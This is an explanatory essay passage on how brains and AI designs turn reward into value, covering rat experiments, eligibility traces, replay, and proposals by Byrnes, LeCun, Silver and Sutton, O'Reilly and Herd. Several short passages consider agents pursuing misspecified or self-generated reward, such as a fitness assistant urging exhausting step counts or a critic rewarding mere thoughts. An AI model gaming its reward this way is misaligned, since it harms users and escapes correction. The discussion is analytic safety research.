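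Dopamine neurons respond to salt itself in a similar way. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that their firing fell below its usual level when rats with enough salt tasted a salty solution. After the rats were depleted of salt, the same taste produced larger peaks in firing than sugar did. This shows that the body's needs affect the response to a taste, but the lever experiment is harder to explain because those rats changed their behaviour before tasting anything.

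Rats don't always adjust so quickly. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected so that neither delivered anything. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, as if they didn't know that sugar water is especially good when they're thirsty. Rats that had previously drunk it while thirsty pressed the lever much more.

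Byrnes argues that the contrast arises because predictions of bodily reactions fade within seconds if there is a delay, a distraction or an extra step before the outcome, while valence guesses reach much further ahead. The salt spray arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, but the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open its flap. The thought of pressing therefore didn't produce a strong prediction of drinking for the Steering Subsystem to combine with their thirst. The rats had to drink while thirsty before their valence guess could make up for this.

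One of Balleine's experiments supports this explanation. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it often when full, but they seldom opened the flap to get the food. Only the action closer to the food adjusted to their hunger at once. The smell of food at the flap might account for this, but a more careful study in 1995 also found that direct experience mattered more for distant outcomes than for nearly immediate ones.

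Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that night. The next morning he set off to buy more watermelon and felt no nausea until he could see the stalls. In January 2026, Byrnes added that he had oversimplified this case. After gagging on the watermelon, Dickinson would probably feel sick at the mere thought of it, so some bodily predictions can extend further than Byrnes had suggested.

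Byrnes offers an explanation for a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas that seems at first to contradict him. The rats had to walk from a lever to a drink, yet as soon as they lacked salt, how much they pressed the lever depended on their earlier exposure to salt water. Rats whose lever had given salt water pressed no more than rats whose lever had given plain water and who had received salt water without pressing. Byrnes concludes that the rats had not connected the lever with salt in particular. In his explanation, being in the cage produced a weak prediction of salt, which raised the valence of whatever the rats thought of doing, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do. The equal pressing rules out a specific link between the lever and salt, but it also fits any theory in which needing salt makes rats generally more active in a place where they have found it.

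Byrnes offers another explanation for the original salt result. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at times and tasted slightly salty food, so their valence guess could have generalised from that experience without help from innate rules. He thinks this is less likely but worth checking. He now marks his older post on the experiment, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, as deprecated because it contains "lots of mistakes and confusions".

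Other theories can explain the sudden change too. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), the body's current state can change how strongly a learned cue attracts an animal, without new learning. The paper cites experiments in which rats short of salt drank a bitter or sour liquid that had once contained salt, although it no longer did and the rats had never tasted salt while short of it. The model in *Reward Bases* (2024) keeps a separate prediction for each kind of reward and weights it by current need. To fit the lever experiment, the weight on salt would have to change from negative to positive.

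The experiment by Papageorgiou and colleagues with pellets and sugar solution showed that ordinary food raises the same problem. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that a food cue released less dopamine once rats had eaten their fill, before they had received the food after the cue while full. Stored values that depend on hunger could explain such results if the rats had previously met the cue at different levels of hunger. That explanation is less plausible for the salt-deprived rats, whose need was new to them. Their behaviour is therefore good evidence that animals predict the kind of outcome as well as its value. It does not establish that they combine these predictions through Byrnes's circuit, since a set of adjustable weights could also combine them.

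### Would the circuit work?

Byrnes says he has run the algorithm only in his head and has not simulated it. He is optimistic that, with suitable settings and perhaps minor changes, it would behave as he describes. Readers have raised two technical objections.

The more serious problem is with the loop from the predictor to its own supervisor. A constant output satisfies the loop because its value now equals its value 0.3 seconds later, but so does a wave that repeats every 0.3 seconds. A reader pointed out that such a wave would have zero error in defer-to-predictor mode, so learning would never remove it, and suggested that epileptic seizures might be a failure of this kind.

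Byrnes agreed that the error would be zero, but he didn't think the wave would arise. The predictor computes its output from the context, so the output stays constant if the context does, unless learning changes the connections. Learning can be slow enough not to cause rapid swings. The reader objected that slow learning would also make a person slow to flinch. Byrnes replied that the speed of learning and the speed of response are separate. Someone could learn over many golf games to flinch at an approaching ball and then flinch instantly. He added that goosebumps don't flicker on and off several times a second, and that epilepsy has many causes and can begin in regions that don't make predictions of this kind.

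His reply works if the predictor has no activity of its own and only turns inputs into outputs. It is weaker if the predictor contains internal loops or cells that fire rhythmically under constant input, as the reader said real neurons can. The context might also contain a rhythm the predictor could pick up. Simulating realistic neurons could show whether this is a practical problem.

The other objection is to the claim that the output predicts the next override. If the predictor orders enough enzymes, it may prevent the override it was supposed to predict. Byrnes replies with an example in which overrides set production to either 0 or 10. Suppose the output is 2 and this is usually too much, so 90% of overrides are 0 and 10% are 10. Their average is 1, so learning lowers the output. At 1.7, 83% of overrides might be 0 and 17% might be 10. Their average is then 1.7, the same as the output,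 and learning stops. The output equals the average override only because it helped determine that average. Byrnes accepts that "prediction" may be a misleading word, since people usually use it for events the forecast doesn't affect.

The circuit could also be affected by a more familiar instability in TD learning. The valence guess bootstraps and generalises between similar thoughts, which are two parts of the deadly triad, and the circuit skips some updates when attention jumps. If it often skipped the updates that would correct an inflated guess, the guess might keep growing, as in the textbook's two-state example. Frequent overrides would make this less likely, but nobody has calculated how frequent they would need to be.

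Byrnes has revised the anatomy more than any other part of his account. In 2024 he wrote that he had been "really confused about lots of things in 2022" and deleted much of his earlier discussion as incorrect. He also withdrew an argument based on the variety of dopamine signals after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw corrected him. He now places most Thought Assessors in the striatum and neighbouring structures. He estimates that the valence guess takes up about a fifth of the total area in rodents, while the predictors for bodily reactions occupy small clusters in the amygdala, the lateral septum and the shell of the nucleus accumbens.

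Some evidence fits this arrangement. One study found two small groups of amygdala cells, distinct from early development, that respond in different situations and connect to different targets. Another found dopamine neurons that burst at unpleasant events, and four of the five regions they reach are places where Byrnes puts predictors for bodily reactions. A burst there makes sense if it trains a predictor for freezing, since a mouse that freezes in terror should have predicted freezing. Byrnes explains the fifth region, the tail of the striatum, differently. He believes the evidence he has read is consistent with his hypothesis but says he has nothing very solid either way.

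He also leaves open whether the dopamine neurons carry the target for a Thought Assessor or the error between the target and the guess. The circuit can learn from either signal, but recordings of the neurons would look different. During the walk upstairs for a sweater, neurons that carried the target would stay active for the whole 30 seconds, while neurons that carried the error would fire mainly when the idea first occurred and again if the sweater felt better than expected.

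## How can credit reach a cause that lies minutes or months back?

TD(0) moves value back by only one step per repetition, and the steps in Byrnes's circuit last 0.3 seconds. A ten-minute bus ride to a restaurant contains 2,000 steps, so boarding the bus would gain value only after about 2,000 trips. A 30-day month contains 8.64 million steps, which Byrnes rounds to ten million, so learning the value of booking a holiday a month ahead would take far longer than a lifetime.

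Longer time steps would reduce the number of holidays needed. With steps of a day, 30 would be enough, but a learner that updated once a day couldn't tell which of the day's actions had helped. An eligibility trace, as in TD($\lambda$), allows short steps, but it can only credit events whose trace hasn't yet faded.

### How long a synapse stays eligible

Neuroscientists often describe traces in the brain with a *three-factor rule*. If a neuron fires while the neuron it connects to is active, the synapse between them acquires a temporary mark, $e$. The strength of the synapse, $w$, changes only if a third signal $M$, such as a burst of dopamine, arrives before the mark has faded:

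$$\frac{dw}{dt} = e(t)\,M(t)$$

Dopamine reaches a great many synapses at once, and the marks determine which of them it changes.

A trace can be too long as well as too short. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, a 2018 review, gives the example of a baby who grasps at a bottle and succeeds on the third try. Suppose the attempts are a second apart and the milk arrives a second after the last one. If the trace shrinks to 37% of its size every second, the three attempts get credit of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.37, so the successful one gets the most. If the trace takes ten seconds to shrink that much, they get 0.74, 0.82 and 0.90, and the baby learns the failed movements almost as well as the one that worked. For simple actions, theorists therefore expected a trace of about 0.2 to 2 seconds.

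Experimenters had little direct evidence until the mid-2010s, when Sho Yagishita and colleagues measured the trace in slices of the nucleus accumbens. They released glutamate, the messenger that normally comes from another neuron, onto a single synapse and made the receiving neuron fire immediately afterwards. They repeated this pairing ten times in a second and used light to trigger dopamine release at various moments. After 15 rounds, the synapse had grown if the dopamine came during the pairing or up to a second after it. Dopamine four seconds after the pairing, or two seconds before it, had no effect.

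*Reinforcement determines the timing dependence of corticostriatal synaptic plasticity in vivo* reports a similar result in living animals. Synapses in the striatum strengthened when reinforcement began one second after the paired activity, but not when rewarding brain stimulation alone followed two seconds after it. The two conditions used different signals, so the comparison doesn't establish the exact limit on the delay.

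Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues (2022), in *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*, looked for the same limit in behaviour. They played mice a half-second tone and delivered water directly to their mouths. The mice learned to lick at the tone if the water came within a second of its start, but not if it came after two seconds. The limit was the same when the researchers stimulated the fibres from the amygdala to the accumbens instead of playing the tone, so it didn't arise in the hearing system. Blocking CaMKII, an enzyme that helps synapses change, prevented learning in mice when it was blocked in the accumbens but not in the prefrontal cortex.

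This is good evidence that the accumbens uses a trace of about a second, but mice can learn over longer gaps. The mice in Jeong's experiments adjusted to a nine-second delay between the start of a tone and the sugar. Yamaguchi's mice had only 180 pairings in a single session, so slower learning might have gone unnoticed.

Other parts of the brain keep longer traces. According to the 2018 review, noradrenaline could strengthen synapses in slices of cortex five seconds after they had been active, but not after ten seconds. In the hippocampus, dopamine could still turn a weakening of the synapse into a strengthening if it arrived a minute late, but not if it arrived ten minutes late. However, the experimenters bathed the hippocampal tissue in dopamine for about ten minutes, which is very unlike a natural burst, and this effect may have more to do with making memories last than with assigning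 credit.

None of these traces would reach back to the start of the bus ride. The one-second trace in the baby example would fall below $10^{-260}$ of its original size in ten minutes. A trace that decayed slowly enough to last the ride would also mark almost everything the passenger saw, did and thought on the way.

### A taste that stays eligible for hours

Animals learn about one kind of cause that lies hours back. If a rat drinks something new and later feels sick, it avoids that taste, an effect called *conditioned taste aversion*. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), in *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, gave rats a saccharin solution and injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, between 1 and 20 hours later. The rats learned the aversion at delays of up to eight hours but not at 20. They also didn't learn it when the nausea came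 before the taste.

Rats that fell ill one to three hours after a new taste took until the seventh test to lose their aversion, while rats that fell ill after four to eight hours had lost theirs by the fourth. A weaker injection produced an aversion at four hours but not at five. Adaikkan and Rosenblum conclude that a new taste leaves a strong trace for about three hours and a weak one for up to eight.

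They also found that CaMKII was unusually active in the insular cortex, which processes taste, from half an hour to three hours after the rats drank. Blocking the enzyme 25 minutes after the drink weakened the aversion even when the illness came at five hours, but blocking it at four hours made no difference. The weak trace therefore seems to need the strong one to start, but something other than this enzyme must sustain it.

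In Byrnes's basic rule for credit assignment, whatever thought is active when the reward arrives gets the credit. For taste, he amends the rule to credit neurons that have stayed in a special flagged state since the meal, and he cites this experiment. The experiment supports a chemical flag better for the first three hours than for the next five.

A lasting flag may also be only part of the mechanism. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and made them ill 30 minutes later. Some of the mice had electrodes in the central amygdala, where 34% of the neurons responded to the flavour when it was new. These neurons quietened after the drink, so continuous firing could not have bridged the gap. When the experimenters stimulated the brainstem neurons that signal illness, the neurons that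 had responded to the flavour became active again, while those that had responded to water barely changed. The more strongly a flavour neuron reacted to this stimulation, the more strongly it responded to the flavour two days later.

Reactivation removes most of the delay, because the brain represents the flavour again while the animal is ill. But something must still mark which neurons the illness signal should reactivate. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest a chemical trace. In their work, a new flavour raised the activity of the enzyme PKA in the amygdala for tens of seconds, and its later effects might last much longer. In a 2026 preprint, *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, Fleming, Pauli and colleagues propose that the messenger acetylcholine helps. Brainstem neurons released it into the amygdala during both the drink and the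 illness, and reducing it impaired learning. It is still unclear whether illness can pick out one new flavour from several.

This kind of learning works over such long delays because the brain considers few possible causes. Mice that had drunk the Kool-Aid safely on four earlier days did not learn to avoid it. Rats readily connect nausea with a taste but not with a sound, and Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea may receive no input about sounds. Evolution could build in this bias because food often causes nausea, but it could hardly have built in one that links a good holiday to filling in a booking form.

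### Replaying the past

The brain also reactivates past experiences without illness as a trigger, often during pauses and rest. In rats, for example, cells in the hippocampus that fired in order along a path can later fire in the same order, or in reverse, within a fraction of a second. This is called *replay*. A learner that updates its values during replay can pass credit along a route without traveling it again.

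In a chain of 100 states with a reward of 1 at the end, a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting, TD(0) needs 199 real journeys to raise the value of the first state to 0.5. A learner that stores one journey and replays it backwards reaches the same value after 100 replays. *Reservoir computing model of prefrontal cortex creates novel combinations* describes a simulation that similarly spreads value backwards from each reward and tends to replay fragments of a route in reverse, which helps the model find efficient paths.

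People show replay too. In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019) taught volunteers a rule for ordering objects, then showed them new objects in a scrambled order. While the volunteers rested afterwards, their brain activity ran through the new objects in the order the rule implied, and faster than they had seen them. The direction reversed after a reward. In another task, *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* found that soon after people saw an outcome, their brain activity represented the states they had just left. Both results fit the idea that replay carries credit backwards, but neither shows that replay changes values.

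*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* discusses an experiment that comes closer. Volunteers learned six sequences of items, made from three starts and two ends. They then learned which end brought a reward for one of the starts. After a rest in which the experimenters measured replay, the volunteers preferred the sequences from the other two starts that led to the rewarded end, although they had not recently been rewarded on those sequences. The experimenters concluded that replay had spread the value. But a model that replays memories according to their context, without calculating values, produced a similar preference after rest. The preference alone therefore isn't enough to conclude that the brain performs a TD update during replay.

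Replaying every moment would also take too long. At a hundred times the original speed, replaying a month would take more than seven hours. The brain would have to skip between important events, such as from the beach to the evening of the booking, so it would need some way to tell which events were important.

### How machines skip the steps in between

Some machine-learning methods pass credit directly to a much earlier moment. In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2019), Chia-Chun Hung and colleagues at DeepMind gave an agent a memory that it could search for past moments. When the agent recalls a moment strongly enough, a procedure called *Temporal Value Transport* adds a share of the agent's current value prediction to the reward for that earlier moment.

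In one task, the agent could pick up a key, then collected apples for small rewards for a while, and finally reached a door that only the key could open. Taking the key earned nothing at the time. With a discount factor of 0.96, a reward 300 steps away counts for about five millionths of its size, so ordinary learning would give taking the key almost no credit. But if the agent recalls the key at the door and predicts a value of 5 there, most of that 5 can go directly to the moment when it took the key. This depends on the agent recalling the right moment.

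*RUDDER* (2019), by Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues, redistributes the reward instead. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a summary of the events so far, learns to predict the total return of an episode. Each step then receives the change in this prediction as its reward. For example, the prediction might start at 0.2, rise to 0.9 when the agent takes the key, stay there along a corridor, and end at 1 when the door opens. Taking the key then earns 0.7, the corridor earns nothing, and opening the door earns 0.1. With the initial 0.2, the total is still 1.

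These changes look like TD errors, but the network learns from complete returns rather than from its own later predictions, so credit doesn't have to move back one step at a time. But the agent must finish enough episodes, including some successful ones, for the network to learn that the key matters.

Newer methods narrow the search for a cause by using knowledge or repetition. In *Latent Reward*, Yun Qu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write code that scores relevant aspects of an agent's behaviour, then trained a network to turn the scores into rewards for single steps. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Lang Feng and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents attempt the same task many times and looked for situations that recurred. If several attempts reached the same web page and then clicked different links, the method could compare how well each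 attempt went from there. Unlike an agent in a simulated shop, a person can't return to exactly the same situation and choose differently.

### A concept that is active at both ends

Byrnes gives the same answer for lunch as for the sweater. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active both on the bus and at the first bite of the sandwich. It is a latent variable, a concept in the world-model that the passenger infers rather than senses.

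Byrnes describes the valence guess as roughly a weighted sum of the concepts in a thought. If $x_i$ is how active concept $i$ is and $w_i$ is its learned weight, then

$$V = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,\delta\,x_i$$

Suppose "I'm getting lunch" has a weight of 0 and is the only concept active at the first bite. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, its weight rises to 0.5. The next day, the valence guess is 0.5 as soon as the passenger boards the bus and thinks of lunch. One update has changed the prediction at all 2,000 steps because they share a weight. This sharing makes learning fast here, although it caused runaway values in the textbook's two-state example.

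Many other concepts are active at the first bite, and each of them gains weight too, so credit can go to the wrong concept, such as the song that was playing in the restaurant. Only repeated experience can separate lunch from the song.

For this to work, the right concept must already exist and be active both when the cause occurs and when its result arrives. A toddler on her first trip to a restaurant may have no thought of lunch on the bus, so the sandwich can't make the bus ride more attractive in this way. Someone with a sore back may know that they bought a new mattress in spring, but the mattress gets no blame unless they think of it when their back hurts. The world-model has to supply the concept, either by learning to predict events or by taking in what other people say. This moves part of the problem of long delays from the value function to the world-model.

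Byrnes's evidence for this mechanism is mostly introspective, along with the fact that people can learn to plan a holiday without taking millions of them. The experiment in which monkeys' dopamine responses reversed after a single trial showed that value can follow an inferred state, but its trials lasted seconds. None of the experiments described here tracked a concept through a ten-minute wait and showed that one reward changed the value the concept had at the start.

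### Can such a simple value function support long plans?

One of Byrnes's readers objected that a value function trained by TD learning is too simple to guide an agent through a very hard task. The agent may never have done anything similar, so the early steps have no learned value, and nobody keeps a long chain of subgoals in mind. The value function can also be inconsistent. For example, the thought of saving a thousand lives doesn't feel a thousand times better than the thought of saving one. The reader thought that a very capable agent would estimate each plan's worth in its world-model, and that its value function would learn to rely on those estimates. The agent would then pursue goals contained in its beliefs, which might differ from anything its value function had learned to rate highly.

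Byrnes agrees that the value function doesn't understand plans, but replies that it doesn't need to, because the world-model supplies the foresight, as it did with the jelly bean. Suppose "eating candy" has a weight of +2 and "standing up while tired" has a weight of −0.5. If the candy is on a nearby table, the world-model might activate "eating candy" at 0.9, which gives a total of 1.3, and the person gets up. If the candy is in a locked cabinet and the lock will probably hold, the activation might be only 0.2, which gives a total of −0.1, and the person doesn't get up.

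The holiday works the same way, without credit having to travel back through the month from the beach to the booking. Someone who has enjoyed beaches already has a positive weight for being on one. When they think of booking a trip, their world-model predicts the beach and the thought becomes attractive, even if they have never booked anything before.

Byrnes adds that people compress long plans into single concepts, such as "I'm following the instructions". He also thinks distant consequences rarely motivate people directly. Someone saving up for a car, for example, is probably proud of saving now because people they admire would approve. The reader accepted that his own motivation probably worked like this, but maintained that approval explains why he keeps working, while explicit estimates in his world-model explain why he chose one project over another.

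Byrnes and the reader agree that the world-model does most of the planning, but they disagree about how closely the resulting goals stay tied to reward. Byrnes argues that an abstract goal motivates a person only if reward has given it some appeal. If someone defined "my utility" as the fraction of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons, increasing it would still seem pointless to them. He also expects experience to keep correcting the value function. For example, a depressed person who puts on jazz and doesn't enjoy it learns not to bother in that mood.

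This correction works well for jazz because the disappointment comes within minutes. A person who spends a career on a goal a century away will never experience the outcome. Any correction has to come from rewards along the way, such as the approval of colleagues, and these may continue even if the plan is bad. Byrnes says experience may fail to correct a mistaken value when an action is irreversible or when the agent deliberately avoids situations that would reveal the mistake. A plan that lasts decades can easily involve both.

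## How do other brain-inspired designs turn reward into value?

Several other researchers have proposed agents with the same main parts as Byrnes's: a source of reward, a learned value function and, usually, a world-model. They disagree about where the reward should come from, how the value function should learn from it, and whether the agent can check a plan against its reward function before acting.

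### A fixed cost that scores imagined states

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, wanted machines to learn more like animals. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that tries to minimise a number called *energy*, which measures its discomfort. Low energy therefore corresponds to high reward. The energy of a state $s$ is the sum of two costs:

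$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

$IC$ is the *intrinsic cost*, the ground truth in this design. Designers hard-wire it, and learning never changes it. A robot's intrinsic cost might rise when its battery runs low or something presses on it too hard, and fall when it stands up or sees joy in the people around it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that the intrinsic cost could penalise violations of hard-coded behavioural rules. $TC$ is the *trainable cost*, or critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

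The critic learns from a memory of past states and their intrinsic costs. In the simplest version, it retrieves a state from time $\tau$ and the intrinsic cost $k$ steps later, and adjusts its prediction to reduce the squared error:

$$[\,IC(s_{\tau+k}) - TC(s_\tau)\,]^2$$

Suppose a robot wanders away from its charger. Ten minutes later, its battery is nearly flat and its intrinsic cost is 8. If the critic had predicted a cost of 2 for the earlier state, an update that moves the prediction halfway to 8 would raise it to 5. The later cost changes the earlier prediction in one update because the rule skips the states in between. This version doesn't bootstrap, so it isn't TD learning. It also misses any cost that arrives earlier or later than $k$ steps. LeCun mentions more complex versions that predict a discounted sum of future costs, and compares his method to the critic training in A2C,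 a standard actor-critic algorithm that does bootstrap.

The agent can act by reflex or by planning. To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world-model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up their energies. The actor then adjusts the actions to lower the total, carries out the first action and plans again. Every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted cost. It can later train a reflex to imitate its plans.

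A textbook TD learner finds out how bad a state is by visiting it or states like it. LeCun's agent can compute the intrinsic cost of a state it has only imagined. If its designers have given it a fixed cost for extreme heat and its world-model predicts the heat of a fire, it can reject a path through a fire the first time it sees one. The agent then needs its critic mainly to predict consequences beyond the end of the simulation. But the critic can also train on imagined states, so a mistake in the world-model could distort the value function even if none of the agent's real experiences were misleading.

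LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be immutable to stop the agent drifting towards bad behaviour. But the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate drives, and another module, the *configurator*, adjusts the weights to suit the current task. If the configurator could set the weight on other people's pain to zero, keeping that drive fixed would do little to prevent bad behaviour.

It is also unclear how a hard-wired function could recognise someone else's pain. Its input is a learned representation of the world, and the designers can't know in advance which part will stand for pain. A battery gauge doesn't have this problem, because the designers can connect it directly. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a post by Byrnes, accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if someone solves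 a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost.

The paper is a proposal and identifies the world-model as the main obstacle. Meta has since built world-models of this kind. V-JEPA 2 (2025), for example, learned from video and then planned a robot arm's movements by comparing predicted states with an image of the goal. Its users supplied the goal for each task, so the experiment didn't test the fixed drives or the critic.

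LeCun (2022) gives reward a small part in learning about the world. In slides for a colloquium, he compares learning to a cake on which pure reinforcement learning is the cherry. He argues that an occasional reward carries a few bits of information, whereas predicting missing parts of the input can supply millions of bits per sample.

### Rewards from the agent's surroundings

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton expect far more from reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI trained on human data is approaching the limits of what that data contains. They want agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions over months or years, rather than from short conversations.

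Silver and Sutton mainly object to rewards that come from *prejudgement*, where an expert rates an agent's answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. An agent that learns this way cannot discover a strategy better than the expert can recognise. They propose *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences. For a cake recipe, the reward would depend on whether the people who ate the cake liked it, not on whether a cook approved of the recipe. Other possible signals are exam results, resting heart rate and the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

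An agent with only a single signal of this kind would make a poor general-purpose assistant, so they sketch a reward function that adapts to its user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output a single number. If the user asked for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user could then report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would retrain the network.

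Suppose the network at first rewards only steps. The agent learns to urge the user to walk 30,000 steps a day, and the user complains of exhaustion. This feedback should teach the network to give less weight to steps and more to sleep. Until it does, the agent gets a high reward for advice that makes the user worse off. Because a learned network computes the agent's reward, the ground truth is in the measurements and the user's reports rather than in the reward itself. Silver and Sutton note that we could treat the user's feedback as the agent's overall reward and the network as a means of maximising it. Byrnes objects that the proposal doesn't explain how such an agent would acquire good motives.

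They name TD learning as one of the tools the field should return to, but don't commit to a particular learning rule. They also want a world-model that predicts reward along with an action's other effects. For example, a health assistant could predict how recommending a gym or a podcast would affect a user's sleep and heart rate, then choose which to recommend.

Sutton's related designs are more specific. The *Alberta Plan* (2022), which he wrote with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, describes an agent that keeps learning its perception, policies, value functions and model of how the world changes throughout its life. In OaK ("options and knowledge"), which Sutton presented in 2025, the agent also sets itself smaller problems, such as reaching a situation with some feature it has learned to detect. It learns to solve each problem and to predict the result, so it can plan in large steps.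 In his lecture slides, Sutton argues that an agent should define even its state by its own experience. The agent would then have to learn to identify its situation, whereas the textbook update rule takes the state as given.

Existing systems cover only parts of this programme. Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by trial and error. It went on to reach a medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker supplies a clear and reliable reward, and fitness has nothing comparable. *Era of Experience* (2026), a post on a personal website, says Silver has left Google DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported seed round of about a billion dollars.

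### Dopamine without temporal differences

Randall O'Reilly and colleagues work much closer to the anatomy of the brain. In 2007 they published PVLV, short for "primary value, learned value", as an alternative to TD for explaining dopamine. Ground truth is the *primary* reward itself, such as food or juice, which excites the dopamine neurons through fixed connections. Two learned systems then change how those neurons respond:

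1. The primary value system, which the model places in the ventral striatum, learns to expect the reward at the time it is due. It inhibits the dopamine neurons at that moment, so an expected reward causes no burst and a missing one causes a pause.
2. The learned value system, which the model places in the amygdala, learns which cues go with reward. It excites the dopamine neurons when such a cue appears.

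Both systems use a rule like Rescorla and Wagner's, and neither corrects a prediction with a later prediction. The learned value system updates only when a primary reward is present or expected. If $r$ is the reward and $L$ is the learned value of a cue that is still active at that moment, then

$$L \leftarrow L + \alpha\,(r - L)$$

With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, $L$ is 0.5 after one trial and 0.75 after two, so the dopamine response to the cue begins on the second trial and then grows. It never appears between the cue and the reward. TD(0) would need one trial for each time step in that gap to move the response back to the cue. PVLV has something like the override in Byrnes's circuit, but not the loop in which a predictor trains on its own output.

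The cue's representation has to be active when the reward arrives, even if the tone or light has already stopped. O'Reilly's group proposes that the prefrontal cortex keeps the cue in working memory, and that dopamine also trains the circuits that control what is kept there. This resembles Byrnes's explanation of how the thought of lunch lasts through the bus ride. The primary value system also needs a signal for when the reward is due, and the model assumes this signal without explaining it.

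The absence of a backward shift fits Jeong and colleagues' recordings in mice, but not the gradual shift that Amo's group reported. Like Rescorla and Wagner's rule, the simple rule also fails to explain why Pavlov's dog salivated at a black square that was never paired with food. O'Reilly's group assigned this kind of learning to a different part of the amygdala and argued that studies of brain damage support the division. The simple rule is also hard to reconcile with Schultz's multistep task, in which dopamine responses matched a sum over several future rewards.

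*A systems-neuroscience model of phasic dopamine*, by Jessica Mollick, O'Reilly and colleagues, presented a larger version in 2020. The model has competing pathways for and against each kind of reward, and separate ones for unpleasant events. When a cue stops predicting food, the model learns evidence against food and leaves the original association largely in place, which helps explain why extinction is not simply the reverse of learning. Mollick and colleagues report that the competing pathways also let the model reproduce learning like that of Pavlov's dog. The extra pathways make the model more realistic but also give it more ways to fit the data.

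PVLV is the most fully implemented of the designs here, since it has been run as a neural network and compared with many conditioning experiments. It is also the narrowest, because it explains a dopamine signal and doesn't plan.

### Reading and editing preferences in the critic

In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), Seth Herd, who worked on the 2020 model, draws a lesson for AI safety from this research. He suggests that human values may be almost exactly values in the reinforcement learning sense, which are estimates of future reward that a critic attaches to concepts. Innate rewards supply the ground truth. The critic extends them by association to cues, then to subgoals such as finishing a piece of code, and perhaps to ideas as abstract as freedom.

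If an AI worked this way, its developers could look for its preferences in one place. Herd imagines prompting a system to think about human flourishing and then pressing a button that increases the weights from all the active concepts into the critic. Byrnes's approximate formula, in which value is a weighted sum of active concepts, shows the effect. Suppose "profit" has a weight of 1 and "flourishing" has a weight of 0. A plan that activates profit at 0.9 and flourishing at 0.1 has a value of 0.9, while a plan that activates them at 0.3 and 0.8 has a value of 0.3. If the developers raise the weight on flourishing to 2, the values become 1.1 and 1.9, so the second plan scores higher without further training.

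Herd considers this a useful tool but not a solution, because developers would still have to find the right concepts, decide what they wanted the system to value, and prevent its values from shifting later. He also says that nearly all the good evidence about the brain's critic comes from animals predicting simple rewards a few seconds ahead, so any claim about its role in abstract thought is an extrapolation.

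A commenter objected that learned values are stored in the actor too. He wrote that heroin would strongly excite his reward system if he took it, yet he doesn't prefer it. He argued that all his past experience had stored the habits that keep him away from heroin in the actor, so someone who examined only his reward circuitry would miss them. Herd replied that the critic had trained those habits, so it still determined his behaviour except where the actor had generalised wrongly. He added that the critic also takes part directly when a person thinks ahead, by giving a very negative value to the predicted withdrawal and degradation.

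The heroin example separates reward from value better than it separates critic from actor. A drug can produce a high reward when someone takes it even though their critic already gives a low value to the *plan* of taking it. But the objection still holds for habits. In an ordinary actor-critic system, editing the critic changes which actions the actor will learn to favour, but doesn't change the actor's existing policy. An actor that chooses an action 95% of the time by habit will keep doing so until enough new errors have retrained it. Herd accepts that habitual actions may not involve the critic until afterwards, if at all. In Byrnes's design, an edit should work faster because valence acts on each thought immediately, though the Thought Generator would still propose thoughts out of old habit.

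Another commenter doubted that a critic could value abstractions safely, because an agent might then reward itself just by thinking about them. Herd replies that real outcomes eventually correct such a critic. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about meat is hungry by evening, and learns that daydreaming doesn't lead to food. He also suggests that imagined events produce weaker signals than real ones. No one has yet tested the button or this safeguard in a working system.

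### Value signals inside language models

Large language models can carry information that looks like value without a critic module. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) looked for this information in several open models, mainly as they solved mathematics problems. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, and the paper calls each position in the list a neuron. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict from this list whether the model's final answer would be correct. They trained the probe by TD learning, then removed inputs until it used less than 1% of the neurons. Its accuracy hardly fell, and they named the remaining inputs "value neurons".

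Before the model had written anything, the probe predicted only moderately well whether the model would solve a problem. Given one problem the model would solve and one it would fail, the probe ranked them correctly about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of problems. Ranking by question length alone was correct 62% of the time, and it did better than the probe on the smallest model. In a related test, probes were right more than 80% of the time by the end of the answer.

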